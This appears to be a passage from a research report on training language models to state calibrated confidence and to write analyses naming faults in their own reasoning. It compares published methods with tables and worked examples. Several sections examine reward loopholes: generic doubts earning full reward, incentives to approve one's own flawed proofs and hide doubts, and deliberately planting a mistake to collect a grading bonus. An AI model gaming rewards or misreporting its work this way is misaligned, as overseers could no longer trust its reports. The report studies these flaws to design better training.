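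Comparing samples and having a teacher check a solution find different faults. If some samples for the film-club problem ended in 63 and others in 71, comparing them would reveal the two missing subtractions. If every sample skipped those subtractions, the samples would show no disagreement to summarize, and the model would learn to be sure of a wrong answer. A teacher that checks the solution itself could still catch the mistake. The teacher also comments on one particular solution, right or wrong, while SaySelf's reasons describe what makes the question hard for the model and always follow a correct answer.

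DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, can flag a step for reasons too advanced for a model with seven billion parameters. Training the small model to reproduce those criticisms may teach it the wording of a check more than how to check. Xu and colleagues raise a similar concern about ordinary training on example responses, which can lead a model to invent facts when the examples contain information it hasn't learned. Doubts drawn from the model's own samples at least concern alternatives it can produce, but they take much more sampling. SaySelf needed nine million sampled answers, while the RLCR warm-up needed 500.

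### Training on critiques of the confidence

In CritiCal, a teacher model critiques the student's stated confidence as well as the reasoning behind it. Zong and colleagues had a student model answer 2,000 questions and state its confidence in each answer. The teacher, GPT-4o, compared each response with a reference solution and wrote whether the confidence was too high or too low, and why. In one example, it suggests a confidence of about 20% because the conclusion is wrong and the student had expressed doubt along the way. Zong and colleagues then trained the student to write such critiques when given the question, its own answer and its confidence, without any reinforcement learning afterward.

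Zong and colleagues also trained the same students on numbers alone, a comparison missing from the RLCR warm-up. The target was 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, or 80% and 20% in a softer version. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on altered competition problems (MATH-Perturb) and on yes/no questions that combine several facts (StrategyQA).

| Method | MATH-Perturb: ECE | AUROC | StrategyQA: ECE | AUROC |
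|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.609 | 0.571 | 0.226 | 0.612 |
| Prompted self-critique | 0.610 | 0.578 | 0.238 | 0.603 |
| Numbers, 0% or 100% | 0.617 | 0.558 | 0.216 | 0.616 |
| Numbers, 20% or 80% | 0.611 | 0.562 | 0.193 | 0.629 |
| Written critiques | 0.588 | 0.593 | 0.179 | 0.644 |

Written critiques did best on both sets, which supports the view that models learn something from explanations that they don't learn from numbers. But the differences are small. The accuracy figures are consistent with test sets of about 230 questions, and at that size chance could easily produce a gap of 0.03 in AUROC. On ComparisonQA, a set of simple factual questions with multiple-choice answers, critiques and numbers gave the same result.

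An ECE of 0.588 also means the model remained badly overconfident on mathematics. It was right 40% of the time, so stating complete certainty after every answer would have given an ECE of 0.60. Supervised critiques barely changed the model's overall confidence, which a calibration reward corrects most easily.

Zong and colleagues also report that a student can surpass its teacher in calibration. After training on critiques, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an ECE of 0.405 on MATH-Perturb, compared with 0.521 for its teacher, GPT-4o. But the student got 68% of the problems right and GPT-4o only 42%, and an overconfident model's ECE falls when its accuracy rises. The student would have reached an ECE of 0.32 by always stating 100% confidence. Its AUROC was 0.457, which means its stated confidence was slightly worse than chance for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

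These results concern the confidence numbers, and no part of CritiCal's training rewards a critique for being correct. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained GPT-5 to write a "confession" after its answer, stating where it had failed to comply, and rewarded the confession's honesty separately from the task. Training could reward an uncertainty analysis separately too, provided there is a way to judge whether the step it names is at fault.

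## Attaching confidence to the reasoning and to single steps

Another way to tie a model's uncertainty to its solution is to have it state more confidence scores. Under RLCR, a model states a single confidence in its final answer, which can't show where the solution is weak. It could also state a confidence for its reasoning, for each step or sentence, or for each of several possible answers. Training can reward these scores much as RLCR rewards its single one, without anyone grading the text around them, so nearly all the results so far concern the scores and not the uncertainty analyses.

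### One extra number for the reasoning

The smallest addition comes from Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*. The model writes its reasoning, answer and analysis as in RLCR, and then states two numbers: an answer confidence cₐ and a reasoning confidence cᵣ, for how truthfully and accurately it has reasoned. The reward is RLCR's reward for the answer confidence, minus a penalty:

if the answer is right: λpos × (cₐ − cᵣ)²

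if the answer is wrong: λneg × cᵣ²

The weights λpos and λneg are 0.4 and 0.15. After a right answer, the model loses reward for any gap between its confidence in the answer and its confidence in the reasoning, such as when it is sure of the answer but not of the reasoning. After a wrong answer, it loses reward for any confidence in the reasoning. If the RLCR model in the film-club problem had also stated a reasoning confidence of 0.8, its reward would have dropped from −0.36 to about −0.46.

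Lee and Lee do not derive which numbers earn the most under this reward, but the formula determines them. Let p be the chance that the answer is right. The expected penalty is

p × λpos × (cₐ − cᵣ)² + (1 − p) × λneg × cᵣ²

Write A for p × λpos and B for (1 − p) × λneg. For a given answer confidence, the penalty is smallest when cᵣ = cₐ × A/(A + B). It then equals k × cₐ², where k = AB/(A + B). The expected reward becomes 2p × cₐ − (1 + k) × cₐ², which is highest at

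cₐ = p/(1 + k)

| True chance of being right | Best answer confidence | Best reasoning confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Stating honest confidence no longer maximizes the reward, which now favors some underconfidence. With the actual weights, the effect on the answer confidence is small. If both weights were 0.5, the reward would be highest at an answer confidence of about 0.63 when the true chance of being correct is 0.7.

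The last column is more relevant to why the analyses are generic. The reasoning confidence that maximizes the reward depends only on the chance that the answer is right, so a model that knows this chance can work out both numbers without examining its reasoning separately. The reward doesn't score individual steps or the wording of the single analysis that precedes both numbers.

### Does the extra number help?

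On questions unlike the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B had a lower average ECE when trained with RL-ARC (0.16) than with RLCR (0.20), but its average AUROC was 0.54 with both.

| Test set | RL-ARC accuracy | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 13% | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| HotpotQA | 48% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| NQ-Open | 49% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
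| StrategyQA | 74% | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Calibration improved most where the model was usually wrong, and got clearly worse on StrategyQA, where the model was right most often. We would expect this pattern if the model had simply become less confident about everything.

Lee and Lee tested a related explanation by shuffling RL-ARC's confidences among the answers. The shuffled confidences had a higher ECE than the originals (0.19 against 0.16 out of distribution), so the originals contain some information about individual answers. But even the shuffled confidences had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR's real ones.

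The ablation on the same questions suggests that the lower ECE comes from the penalty for wrong answers. With only that penalty, ECE was 0.15 and AUROC 0.53. With only the penalty for right answers, ECE was 0.21 and AUROC 0.55, hardly different from RLCR. The lower ECE is odd because the penalty for wrong answers doesn't contain the answer confidence. By itself, it should leave the best answer confidence at p and drive the reasoning confidence to 0 on every question. The answer confidence may have changed because the model writes the two numbers close together, so training that pushes one down also pushes down the other.

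Discrimination improved more in the newer Qwen3-8B, whose average AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.76 to 0.83. However, this average weights six test sets equally, and about 80% of the gain comes from three competition sets that total 100 problems. AUROC rose only from 0.78 to 0.79 on Big-Math and from 0.66 to 0.68 on MATH-500.

The RLCR baseline also seems weak. With Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and Lee's version of RLCR has an AUROC of 0.59 on Big-Math, compared with the 0.73 that Damani and colleagues reported. RL-ARC reaches only 0.60. Lee and Lee drew 8 responses per question instead of 32, which may partly explain the weak baseline.

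They also report that the reasoning confidence became better calibrated, as measured against another language model's judgments of the reasoning. But the judge had to decide whether the reasoning supported the correct answer, which is close to deciding whether the answer was right, and it didn't have to find a faulty step.

### A marker in the middle of the reasoning

A model can also signal doubt before it finishes answering. In an experiment separate from their work on confidence numbers, Guo and colleagues trained a model to insert a special marker into its reasoning whenever it was uncertain about a fact. A program could then pause the model and look up the fact before the model answered, which a confidence stated after the answer doesn't allow.

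| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

An answer with probability p of being right scores 7p − 2 on average without the marker and 3.5p with it. Including the marker therefore gives the higher average score when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. The marker is in effect a stated confidence with only two values, above or below 57%.

The position of an uncertainty marker doesn't affect the reward. A marker beside the doubtful fact gets the same reward as one in the opening sentence, although using more than two markers brings a penalty. After training, the first marker could appear anywhere in the response and didn't cluster near the end. Guo and colleagues take this to confirm that the model flags doubt while it is still reasoning. That is a reasonable conclusion about timing, but it doesn't show that the marker is next to the fact that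 turns out to be wrong.

Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38.0% before training to 58.7% after. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this may only be because the model learned to finish in the required format. The share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. If a missing answer line counts as wrong, about 30% of the completed answers were right before training and 29% after.

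The marker worked better with a small classifier that used the model's activations around the marker to decide whether to look something up. Together they triggered retrieval for 88% of wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. A signal can therefore be useful for triggering a search even if it is imprecise about the fault. Guo and colleagues did not test the marker on mathematics, where there may be no fact to look up.

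### A confidence for every step

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, have a model reason privately and then write its solution to a math problem as a series of steps. The model gives each step a numerical confidence and a short explanation of any doubt about it. With this format, the model can hardly avoid mentioning steps, but its explanations can still be generic.

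The training problems have reference answers but no labels showing whether individual steps are correct. Wu and colleagues therefore combine the step confidences into one number and use the same reward as RLCR to score that number against the final outcome. They tried two ways of combining the confidences.

One is to multiply them. Eight steps at 0.95 give

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

Multiplying the eight confidences of 0.95 gives about 0.66, which is the chance that all eight steps are right if their errors are independent. Taking the minimum instead gives 0.95, which is correct if the errors always occur together. If they never occur together, the chance is 1 − 8 × 0.05 = 0.60. The chance that all eight steps are right can therefore be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95, depending on how the errors are related.

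Errors in a solution often occur together. In the film-club problem, the warm-up model wrongly added 3 and then 2 because of a single misunderstanding. If it had given each addition a confidence of 0.6 and been sure of everything else, the product would have been 0.36, which counts the same doubt twice, while the minimum would have been 0.6.

Multiplying step confidences can also hide overconfidence in individual steps. Wu and colleagues give the example of a wrong ten-step solution with a confidence of 0.8 on every step. Each number is too high, but training does little to correct them because their product is 0.11, which is reasonable for a wrong answer. If the solution's confidence is instead the minimum of the step confidences, the model can only produce 0.11 by giving that confidence to at least one step. Wu and colleagues argue that this encourages the model to give its lowest confidence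 to the step most likely to be wrong.

The minimum encourages the model to give some step a low number, but not to choose the right step, because both the product and the minimum stay the same if the model swaps the numbers between steps. If the warm-up model had been sure of its two additions and put the two confidences of 0.6 on the correct sum of 91 and the correct subtraction of 20, its reward would have been the same under either rule. If training improves the model's choice of which steps get low confidence, it must do so indirectly, for instance because checking the right step also gives a better estimate for the whole solution.

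The model also controls how many steps it writes. If it puts the whole solution into one step, both rules reduce to RLCR's single confidence.

### What the step numbers achieved

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They gave GPT-5 each solution and the correct final answer, and had it judge every step.

| Confidence from | Whole answer: AUROC | Brier score | Single steps: AUROC | Brier score |
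|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.715 | 0.599 | 0.617 | 0.419 |
| Training on one number for the answer | 0.902 | 0.161 | – | – |
| Training on the product of steps | 0.883 | 0.166 | 0.741 | 0.305 |
| Training on the minimum of steps | 0.863 | 0.194 | 0.788 | 0.251 |

Training on final outcomes alone clearly improved the confidence numbers for single steps. Taking the minimum of those numbers worked better for steps than multiplying them, as the ten-step example suggests. For confidence in the whole answer, a single number did at least as well as either method. The test had only 100 problems, so the small differences between the trained models could be due to chance.

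The confidence stated for single steps remained badly calibrated, however. GPT-5 judged 53.7% of the steps from the model trained on the minimum to be correct. Stating a confidence of 0.537 for every step would give a Brier score of 0.249, slightly better than the model's 0.251. The model's confidence scores separate correct steps from incorrect ones fairly well, but their miscalibration cancels that benefit in the Brier score.

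Even the AUROC of 0.788 doesn't show that the model can locate its mistakes, because it compares steps from different problems. A model could score well by giving low confidence to every step of a hard problem and high confidence to every step of an easy one. Wu and colleagues found that the confidences within a response tend to be highly correlated, and that wrong solutions often contain several errors. A better test would compare right and wrong steps within the same solution.

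The paper's sample response illustrates both problems. It correctly answers a question about rhombi on a hyperbola with 480. The first "step" contains almost the entire derivation and has a confidence of 1. The second only confirms the first, also with a confidence of 1. The third has a confidence of 0.95, and the only doubt given is that someone might interpret the problem's phrasing differently. This resembles the generic analysis of the film-club problem, except that here there was no mistake to find. One sample can't show how common this is, but it shows that a format with a number for every step can still produce generic doubts.

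Lee and Lee's comparison is less favorable to Wu and colleagues' method, which had an average AUROC on mathematics of 0.50 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.71 with Qwen3-8B, below RLCR's 0.58 and 0.76. The method may need a stronger starting model, or may depend on training details that differed between the two studies.

### Confidence for every token

Training with PPO provides an even finer signal, because PPO's second network predicts the reward at every token. Wu and colleagues used this prediction as a confidence score. At the last token, it worked very well for the whole answer, with an AUROC of 0.881 and a calibration error of 0.06, the lowest calibration error of any method they tested on BeyondAIME.

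The prediction was much less useful within a solution. It fell when the model ran into a contradiction, resorted to guessing or made little progress, but not at the earlier mistake that had caused the contradiction. Similarly, it rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that led to it.

This is because the network learns to predict the chance that the final answer will be right, given the text so far. A correct step can lower the predicted chance by showing that the approach has failed, and a wrong step may leave it unchanged if the network can't detect the error. In the film-club solution that ends at 71, the model never detects a contradiction, so the predicted chance might never fall.

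### Where labels for steps come from

To reward confidence in the right place, training needs a separate verdict on each place. For factual text, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, obtain one by checking every sentence. Their models write a long answer about a person, place or other subject, with a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A language model compares the sentence with web search results or a Wikipedia page and gives it a factuality score. With both values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward for a sentence with factuality f and confidence c rises with

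f × log c + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)

The reward averages this over the sentences. Each confidence has its own target, so the reward falls if the model swaps a true sentence's high confidence with a false sentence's low one. Under Wu and colleagues' rules, the swap wouldn't change the reward.

On its own, this reward has the same loophole as the log score, but Zhang and colleagues also reward informative text and correct format. They report that the trained models' answers were as long and as accurate as before training.

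One version was trained with GRPO and another with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Both responses in a pair contain the same sentences, but the better one has the checked scores and the worse one has different, randomly chosen scores. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the dataset used for training, with separate subjects for testing. Correlation means the rank correlation between confidence and factuality.

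| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, prompted | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Comparing several sampled answers (LUQ) | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 |
| Supervised training only | 0.089 | 0.151 | 0.59 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.060 | 0.082 | 0.63 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.62 |

The untrained model has a low calibration error but barely distinguishes accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. LoVeC does fairly well on both measures and was about 20 times as fast as LUQ, which needs several answers to every question. As with the step numbers, though, some of the correlation could come from recognizing obscure subjects rather than identifying the false sentence in a given answer.

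Labeling the sentences is the expensive part. For DPO, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label them once, before training. GRPO produces new text throughout training, and they considered GPT-4o too expensive for that, so they used a copy of the model itself. Replacing GPT-4o with a copy of the model made the DPO version only slightly worse, so a small model can apparently label factual sentences well enough if it is given the evidence.

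In mathematics, there is usually no page to compare a step with, so the checker has to follow the argument. A model that made a mistake while solving the problem may make it again while checking. Checking steps also takes many more judgments than checking final answers. RLCR's mathematics training used 15,000 problems with 32 responses to each, so one pass requires 480,000 comparisons of final answers, which a simple program can do. If each solution had eight steps, labeling them all would take 3.84 million verdicts from a capable checker.

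Sampling could replace the checker by stopping a solution after each step, having the model finish it 16 times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A solution with eight steps would need 128 extra completions. Like PPO's second network, this method measures the chance of eventually succeeding, so a drop after a step would be evidence of a mistake there but not proof.

Some mistakes are omissions that don't appear in any written step. In the film-club solution that ends at 71, a checker could mark down the sentence that claims the other overlaps are "already subtracted". But if the model had left that sentence out, every remaining step would be correct, and the checker could find the mistake only by looking for what the solution omits.

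*MM-Boundary* (He and colleagues, 2025) extends step confidence to models that handle images as well as text. Lee and Lee cite it when they compare their penalty with simpler ways of combining confidences. Taking the arithmetic mean of the reasoning and answer confidences gave an out-of-distribution ECE of 0.25, and the geometric mean gave 0.23, both higher than the 0.20 of RLCR without a reasoning confidence. Adding a reasoning confidence therefore doesn't help by itself, because it also matters how training uses it.

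### Confidence over several answers

A model can be specific about its doubt without mentioning a step, by naming the other answers it considers possible. In the film-club problem, a model might give 63 a confidence of 0.5, 71 a 0.3 and 76 a 0.1. A reader could trace the difference of 8 between 63 and 71 to the trio's and pair's shared films, even though the model doesn't mention them.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains models to do this by extending RLCR. The model reasons about several possibilities at once, then writes K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the K confidences. When K is 1, this is the RLCR reward. When a question has only one correct answer, a format reward also requires the confidences to add up to at most 1. This discourages high confidence in several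 incompatible answers, which RLCR allows.

In a medical example, a patient is coughing up blood and has a fever, and the model gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. In its reasoning, it ranks bronchitis lower because this symptom is more common in other conditions, and it cites the patient's low weight as a reason to suspect tuberculosis. These reasons are specific, but they distinguish between diagnoses rather than identify a weak step in an argument.

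Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time. The table compares this model's confidence in its top answer with the confidence of a model trained with ordinary RLCR.

| Test set | ECE, one answer | ECE, three answers | Brier score, one answer | Brier score, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Programming | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
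| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

On medical diagnosis, the three-answer model listed more correct diagnoses than three separate samples from the one-answer model (0.77 against 0.65 on average) and used fewer than half as many tokens. But its top answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the one-answer model.

On HotpotQA, calibration got much worse. Puri and colleagues found that the model tends to make its confidences in its three answers add up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be correct. One was correct only 27% of the time, so the model should have left most of the probability unassigned, but training didn't teach it to.

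The reward gives only a weak incentive to correct this habit. Suppose each of the three answers has a 9% chance of being right and the model gives each a confidence of one third. Lowering each confidence to the calibrated value of 0.09 would improve the average Brier score by about 0.06, while including the correct answer in the list is worth 1.

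## Checking whether the analysis names a real fault

A model can give every step its own confidence number and still write a false explanation beside it. In the sample response from Wu and colleagues, the only written doubt was about how to interpret the problem. To judge an uncertainty analysis, a person or a program has to compare its criticism with the solution's actual faults, and a reward for better text has to depend on that comparison. Most methods for doing this come from research on checking solutions in general, and researchers have applied only a few of them to models with calibration training.

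### Finding the first wrong step

The simplest measure uses solutions in which people have already marked the mistakes. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a model reads a math problem with a step-by-step solution and gives the position of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. Errors include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, and missing conditions or justifications. The annotators marked only the first error because later steps can follow correctly from a false premise, which makes them hard to judge. The set has 3,400 cases, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

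As *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains, the score combines the accuracy on flawed solutions, a, with the accuracy on correct ones, b:

F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

A model that approves every solution has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is 0. A model that writes only generic analyses also scores 0, because it never names a step. One that finds the right step in half of the flawed solutions and approves 90% of the correct ones scores 0.64.

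To score an RLCR model this way, a judge could read each analysis and record the step it criticizes, or −1 if it criticizes none. The generic analysis of the film-club answer 71 would get −1, while the correct label is the step that claims the other overlaps are already subtracted. The analysis of the answer 76 would count as a success because it criticizes the faulty additions. Its mistaken explanation would not lower the score because F1 doesn't measure whether the reason given is correct.

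The review reports that on ProcessBench, the best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, roughly matched GPT-4o but fell short of o1-mini. These early results are of little use now because all three models are long out of date. Newer tests suggest that locating errors is still hard for much stronger models, at least in the records of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy was 63.2% on short scientific tasks and at most 26.8% on long software tasks. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 1.47 steps on the short tasks and 6.9 on the long ones.

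These percentages need a baseline. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records from AI systems doing scientific work, 68.1% of first errors occur at the first step. A program that always names the first step therefore scores 68.1%, while random guessing scores about 7%. A useful analysis has to locate errors more accurately than the best constant guess, just as a useful confidence number has to beat a constant one.

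An error also doesn't always show up in the step where it began. Suppose the film-club solution that reaches 76 ends with a check that adds the 53 films the friends saw alone to the 10 they shared and gets 63. An analysis that calls this last line suspicious identifies the contradiction but not the two additions that caused it. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) test whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it, and whether it gives a valid basis for the next step. They prove that the second test can expose a problem earlier than the first, and that the first test alone can't always find that point. Their method looks more closely wherever the two tests disagree, then compares the candidate steps to find the origin. They report consistent improvements over other ways of checking solutions.

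An RLCR model has to find faults in its own solution. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models locate their own errors more accurately when they write their reasoning as separate steps than when they write it as continuous text. The advantage grew with model size, and smaller models missed the first error more often. Most calibration experiments use models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so these models' generic analyses may partly reflect a limited ability to find errors. The paper took its reference error locations from three frontier models, not from people, and used the earliest location when the three disagreed.

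### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A model can name the right step without understanding the fault. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures both the verdict and the reason. It uses 888 proofs that models wrote for university-level problems. Experts marked the errors throughout each proof instead of stopping at the first one, because a model may make a harmless slip in notation before the mistake that ruins the argument. They labeled the harmless errors recoverable and the ruinous ones fatal.

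Other models then judged whether each proof was valid and explained why. The table's last column counts a rejection only if the explanation also agrees with the experts' annotations.

| Model | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs | Rejects them for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
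| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections rest on a wrong or incomplete reason. Across the eleven models Kong and colleagues tested, counting a rejection only if its reason is correct lowers the share of rejected proofs by an average of 12.3 percentage points. The models were judging other models' proofs, not stating their confidence, but the results show how often a correct judgment comes with a faulty explanation. A reward based only on the judgment would give full credit even when the explanation is faulty.

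The grader in this experiment was gpt-oss-120b, one of the weakest models in the table at finding errors. When given the experts' annotations, it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. Grading an analysis against these annotations is evidently much easier than writing a good analysis, so the hard part of checking is producing the annotations.

### Swapped analyses and planted faults

Two other tests need no expert labels. The first checks whether an analysis is specific to its solution. A reader sees one solution and two analyses, one of them written for a different solution, and has to pick the one that matches. If the analyses are generic, the reader will be right about half the time.

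Both solutions should answer the same problem, because otherwise the reader can match the analysis to its solution by topic. The generic film-club analysis mentions films and friends, so nobody would match it to a geometry problem. But its remark about the wording fits the solution ending at 71 and the one ending at 76 equally well, whereas the criticism of adding 3 and 2 fits only the second. The test would detect this difference, but it can't show whether a criticism is correct.

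One could test whether an analysis is correct by planting a fault in a solution, for example by changing the subtraction of 6 to 3 in the correct film-club solution and carrying the result through to a final answer of 66. The model then writes an analysis, and a program checks whether it names the altered line. The model also analyzes the unaltered solution as a control. If it criticizes that line in 60 of 100 altered solutions but also in 25 of 100 unaltered ones, only the difference of 35 points is evidence of detection. A model that detects planted faults might still miss its own mistakes, because it may repeat them while checking.

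For calibration-trained models, both tests are this report's proposals. Damani and colleagues removed the analysis or had the model write it again, but they didn't swap analyses between solutions or plant faults. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts on individual steps with the confidence numbers, but not with the written explanations.

Lee and Lee used their language-model judge to assess the calibration of RL-ARC's reasoning confidence and to measure shallow reasoning, the share of all responses with a right answer but wrong or irrelevant reasoning. Compared with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC reduced shallow reasoning more than the other training methods did. Both measures concern the reasoning before the answer, so they don't test the uncertainty analysis.

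Lee and Lee warn that such a judge can introduce errors. These matter most when the fault being counted is rare. Suppose 47 of 100 answers are right and 3 of those rest on bad reasoning. A judge that catches all 3 but also wrongly flags 5% of the 44 sound solutions would report about 5 cases of shallow reasoning, about 2 of them false. Training could then seem to reduce shallow reasoning merely by making the style of the solutions easier for the judge to follow.

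### Paying only for faults that exist

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, put the content of an analysis into the reward itself. They wanted to train a model to write mathematical proofs, which have no final answer for a program to check, so they first trained a verifier. It reads a proof, describes any faults, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs on the same scale. If s is their score and s′ the verifier's, the reward for the score is

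R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

A separate format reward, R_format, checks that the response contains an evaluation and a score.

This has the same gap as RLCR's reward. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score gets the full reward even if the faults it describes don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. It checks whether each reported fault is real, whether the analysis explains it correctly, and whether the faults justify the score. Its grade, R_meta, is also 0, 0.5 or 1, and the new reward for the verifier is

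R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The parts are multiplied, so a correct score earns nothing if all the reported faults are invented. The table applies the grading rules to the film-club solution that ends at 71, where the correct score is 0 and the format is valid.

| Verifier's analysis | Score given | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the two missing subtractions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
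| Finds them and adds a false objection | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Objects only to the problem's wording | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds no fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third row resembles the generic analysis that the RLCR model wrote. Without the meta-verifier it would earn the full reward of 1.

In the last row, an analysis that overlooks the fault gets a perfect grade from the meta-verifier because, under the grading rules, an analysis that reports no faults counts as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors. The meta-verifier penalizes only invented faults, and the score reward handles missed ones. This makes the meta-verifier's task easier, because checking a specific claim is simpler than searching the proof for errors.

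With the meta-verifier in the reward, the average grade of the verifier's analyses on a set of validation proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. A reward for the score alone would not have measured this improvement in the text. However, the meta-verifier assigned these grades and its approval was also part of the training reward, so some of the rise could reflect text that suits this grader rather than text that experts would prefer. The analyses already averaged 0.85 when only the score was rewarded, so most were fairly good and invented faults were a limited problem for this large model.

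### Analyzing one's own proof

The proof-writing model gets a reward that is closer to RLCR's. Shao and colleagues had noticed that when a model writes a proof and evaluates it in the same response, it tends to claim success even where the separate verifier easily finds flaws. They therefore trained it to write a proof followed by an analysis and a score, and rewarded both parts:

R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

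Here s is the verifier's score for the proof. A correct proof with an accurate analysis earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model names a real fault and gives the proof a score of 0, but nothing if the model claims the proof is correct. The reward for a worthless proof therefore depends entirely on the analysis.

There is still a tilt toward approval. Suppose that a proof is either perfect or worthless, that the chance of it being worthless is w, and that the model names a real fault in a worthless proof with probability h. Approving the proof earns the analysis part of the reward with probability 1 − w, and criticizing it does so with probability w × h. Criticism pays better only if

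w > 1 ÷ (1 + h)

A model that can find the real fault half the time does best to voice its doubts only when it is at least two-thirds sure that the proof is worthless. A model that rarely finds real faults does best to keep its doubts to itself.

The published results on self-analysis mostly concern its usefulness. When the model wrote 32 proofs of a problem and chose the one it had scored highest, the chosen proofs were clearly better than average. Shao and colleagues report that when the model failed to solve a competition problem completely, it typically identified the real faults in its proof, but they give no figure for how often.

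### Adding a text score to RLCR

The DeepSeekMath-V2 reward uses the plain difference between two scores, which encourages exaggeration instead of calibrated confidence. Getting both a calibrated number and a truthful analysis would require combining the check on the text with RLCR's Brier penalty.

Multiplying the two doesn't work. RLCR's reward is negative for wrong answers, so multiplying the −0.36 from the film-club problem by a grade of 0 would turn it into 0, and the model would gain by writing a bad analysis. Multiplying the grade by 1 − (q − correct)², which is never negative, creates a different problem. Suppose analyses of right answers get a grade of 1 on average and analyses of wrong answers 0.5, because real faults are hard to find. The grade then gives more weight to cases in which the answer is right. With a 70% chance of being right, the model would do best by stating

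0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

Adding the grade avoids this. With m for the grade and λ for its weight, the reward would be

R = correct − (q − correct)² + λ × m

As long as the grader ignores the stated confidence, the model still scores best by stating its actual chance of being right. But the weight on the grade, λ, has to stay small, because a model could make an obvious mistake on purpose, name it, and state a confidence of 0, which would earn λ every time. An honest attempt with chance p of success earns p² plus λ times the average grade. With λ = 0.24 and an average grade of 0.5, the deliberate mistake earns more whenever p is below about 35%. With λ = 0.05, the threshold is about 16%.

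### Other rewards for the content of a judgment

Rewarding a verifier's explanations may also improve its verdicts. Kong and colleagues trained one verifier with rewards for verdicts alone and another with rewards for both verdicts and explanations. Before training, the model rejected 51.6% of invalid proofs. That rose to 67.3% with verdict rewards alone and 72.1% with both, and both verifiers accepted about 66% of valid proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference between the verifiers is fewer than five proofs, and DeepSeekMath-V2 found no such gain. Unlike the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, Kong and colleagues' grader compared each explanation with an expert's, so it could also penalize missed errors.

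*EnGRICH* (2026) uses a similar comparison to train models that judge which of two responses is better. Part of the reward is an F1 score for how well the points in a model's critique match those in a human critique, so both missing and superfluous points lower it. Removing this part lowered critique quality more than any other change tested.

A model can also mark the fault instead of describing it. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains models to check images, compares written explanations with rectangles drawn around the faulty area. It reports substantially better performance when such marks are combined with decoupled training objectives. In mathematics, the model could give the number of the faulty step, and a simple program could compare it with a label. This would check precisely where the model locates the fault, but not its reason for calling the step wrong.

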